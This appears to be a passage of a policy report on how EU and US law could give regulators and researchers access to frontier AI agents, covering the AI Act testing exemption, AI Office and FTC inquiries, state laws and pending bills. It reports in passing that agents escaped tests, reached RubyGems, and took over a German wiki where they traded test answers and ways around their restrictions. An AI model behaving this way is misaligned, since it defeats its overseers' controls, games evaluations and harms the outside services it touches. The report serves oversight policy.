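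Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight should move toward the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and their work across other systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is more optimistic about the existing rules and considers them able in principle to handle agents' tool use and planning, though the details need closer analysis. But a rule can cover the harness without giving outside testers, or anyone else, a right to inspect it.

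### Are accidents during testing exempt?

The summer's incidents happened during tests, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers a test in which an agent got out of the simulation it was supposed to stay in.

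The Commission reads its powers broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that duties on the most advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. It also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption does cover such escapes.

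Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company puts a system to use internally, even if no customer has it, but that research and testing before that point remain exempt. On this reading, the Act would probably cover an agent that OpenAI's engineers use every day, but it might not cover a model that attacks a website during an early cybersecurity test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation designed around placing things on a market.

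The Commission's broad reading makes sense as policy, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But it fits the wording of the exemption less easily, and a court could reject it. The dispute matters less for coding agents already on sale, because the exemption covers work done before a model reaches the market. A vendor could not easily use the exemption to keep the Commission away from such a product.

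### Where the European inquiries stand

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release.

A regulator that learns of incidents mainly from companies' own reports can easily miss one. In September, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), EU officials were looking into how OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for programmers. The agents had left about 18,000 messages there, trading test answers and ways around their restrictions. The Commission had received an incident report on that case, but according to Soares, OpenAI had not filed a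 required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

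In these two cases the Commission had not yet used its power to demand access to a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, it is unclear what kind of access the agency has. If it has only the access that approved customers have, its tests will reveal much less than the implementing regulation would allow.

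### What American law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an outside assessment, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

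California's emergency services office receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both are exempt from public records requests, though the office will publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027. A company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The law would not give a researcher access to Claude Code's change log or session counts.

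New York's RAISE Act will create a state office to oversee large developers and give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also relies on companies' own disclosures and does not require an independent audit.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel evidence under existing federal law. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing both companies. The FTC reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

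Consumer protection law suits some questions about agents better than the AI Act does, because it covers what a company tells its customers. If a vendor claimed that its agent deletes files without approval in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions, the FTC could ask for the records behind that figure without having to show a risk to the whole country. But the agency investigates in private and generally can't release the documents it collects, so researchers would probably have to wait for a complaint or a settlement.

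Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

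The SAFE AI draft would do the most to strengthen embedded evaluation, because companies could no longer withdraw their invitations to evaluators. Approval before release would help users of coding agents the least, because it would not cover faults that arise in the harness after release, such as Claude Code's in spring 2026. Whether outside researchers could read any of the government's findings would depend on the final text and the regulator's rules.

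### A model from social media

The EU already has a law that gives independent researchers access to companies' internal data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a researcher who wants to study a systemic risk on a very large platform applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can protect the data. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't hold the data or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative. The researcher must publish her results free of charge.

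This arrangement avoids two problems with vendors' own programmes, because the company doesn't pick the researchers or decide whether its objection succeeds. Companies can still strongly resist giving researchers access. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and it had already reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on similar grounds. The route to non-public data opened only in October 2025, more than a year and a half after the Act began to apply in full.

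The law applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover coding agents, because an agent working in a programmer's terminal is neither a platform nor a search engine. Codex would also be too small, with about 10 million monthly users. ChatGPT's search feature is more likely to qualify, because OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for it in the EU in 2025, but designating it would not require OpenAI to give access to Codex's logs.

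Legislators could write a similar rule for agents, starting with access to session counts by version and trajectories from users who consent. The process would have to be faster, because a regulator can take up to 80 working days to decide on a request for non-public data, and all three Claude Code faults began and ended in under seven weeks. Standing approval would work better, since a researcher vetted once could then request specified records whenever a product changes.

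### The case against compulsory access

Companies worry that regulators will leak their secrets. A government office that can inspect several developers' models would hold information that each developer's competitors would value highly. The EU binds officials and outside experts to confidentiality, and the Commission must check an expert's security before appointing them. These protections reduce the risk of a leak, but they also mean the public may see very little. Publishing an evaluation's counts and conclusions while keeping code private would be better than keeping the whole evaluation secret.

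Security is a stronger objection when a regulator asks for weights, and switching off the developer's logs could hide misuse of the regulator's own account. Two precautions proposed for other outside evaluators would also help here. The weights can stay on the developer's servers, and an independent body can hold the access logs. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical safeguards for this kind of remote study.

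Regulators may also lack the staff to use the access they demand. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If each worked 46 weeks a year and did nothing else, the unit could complete about 16 projects a year the size of Apollo's 100-person-week project at OpenAI. More than 30 companies have already received requests for information. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the Commission plans to expand its evaluation capacity by 2027.

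Limited capacity is a reason to choose targets carefully and to begin by requesting records a small team can check, such as change logs and session counts. The Commission can also hire outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo, two of the organizations best qualified for the work, have current agreements with OpenAI. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between experienced experts and more independent ones.
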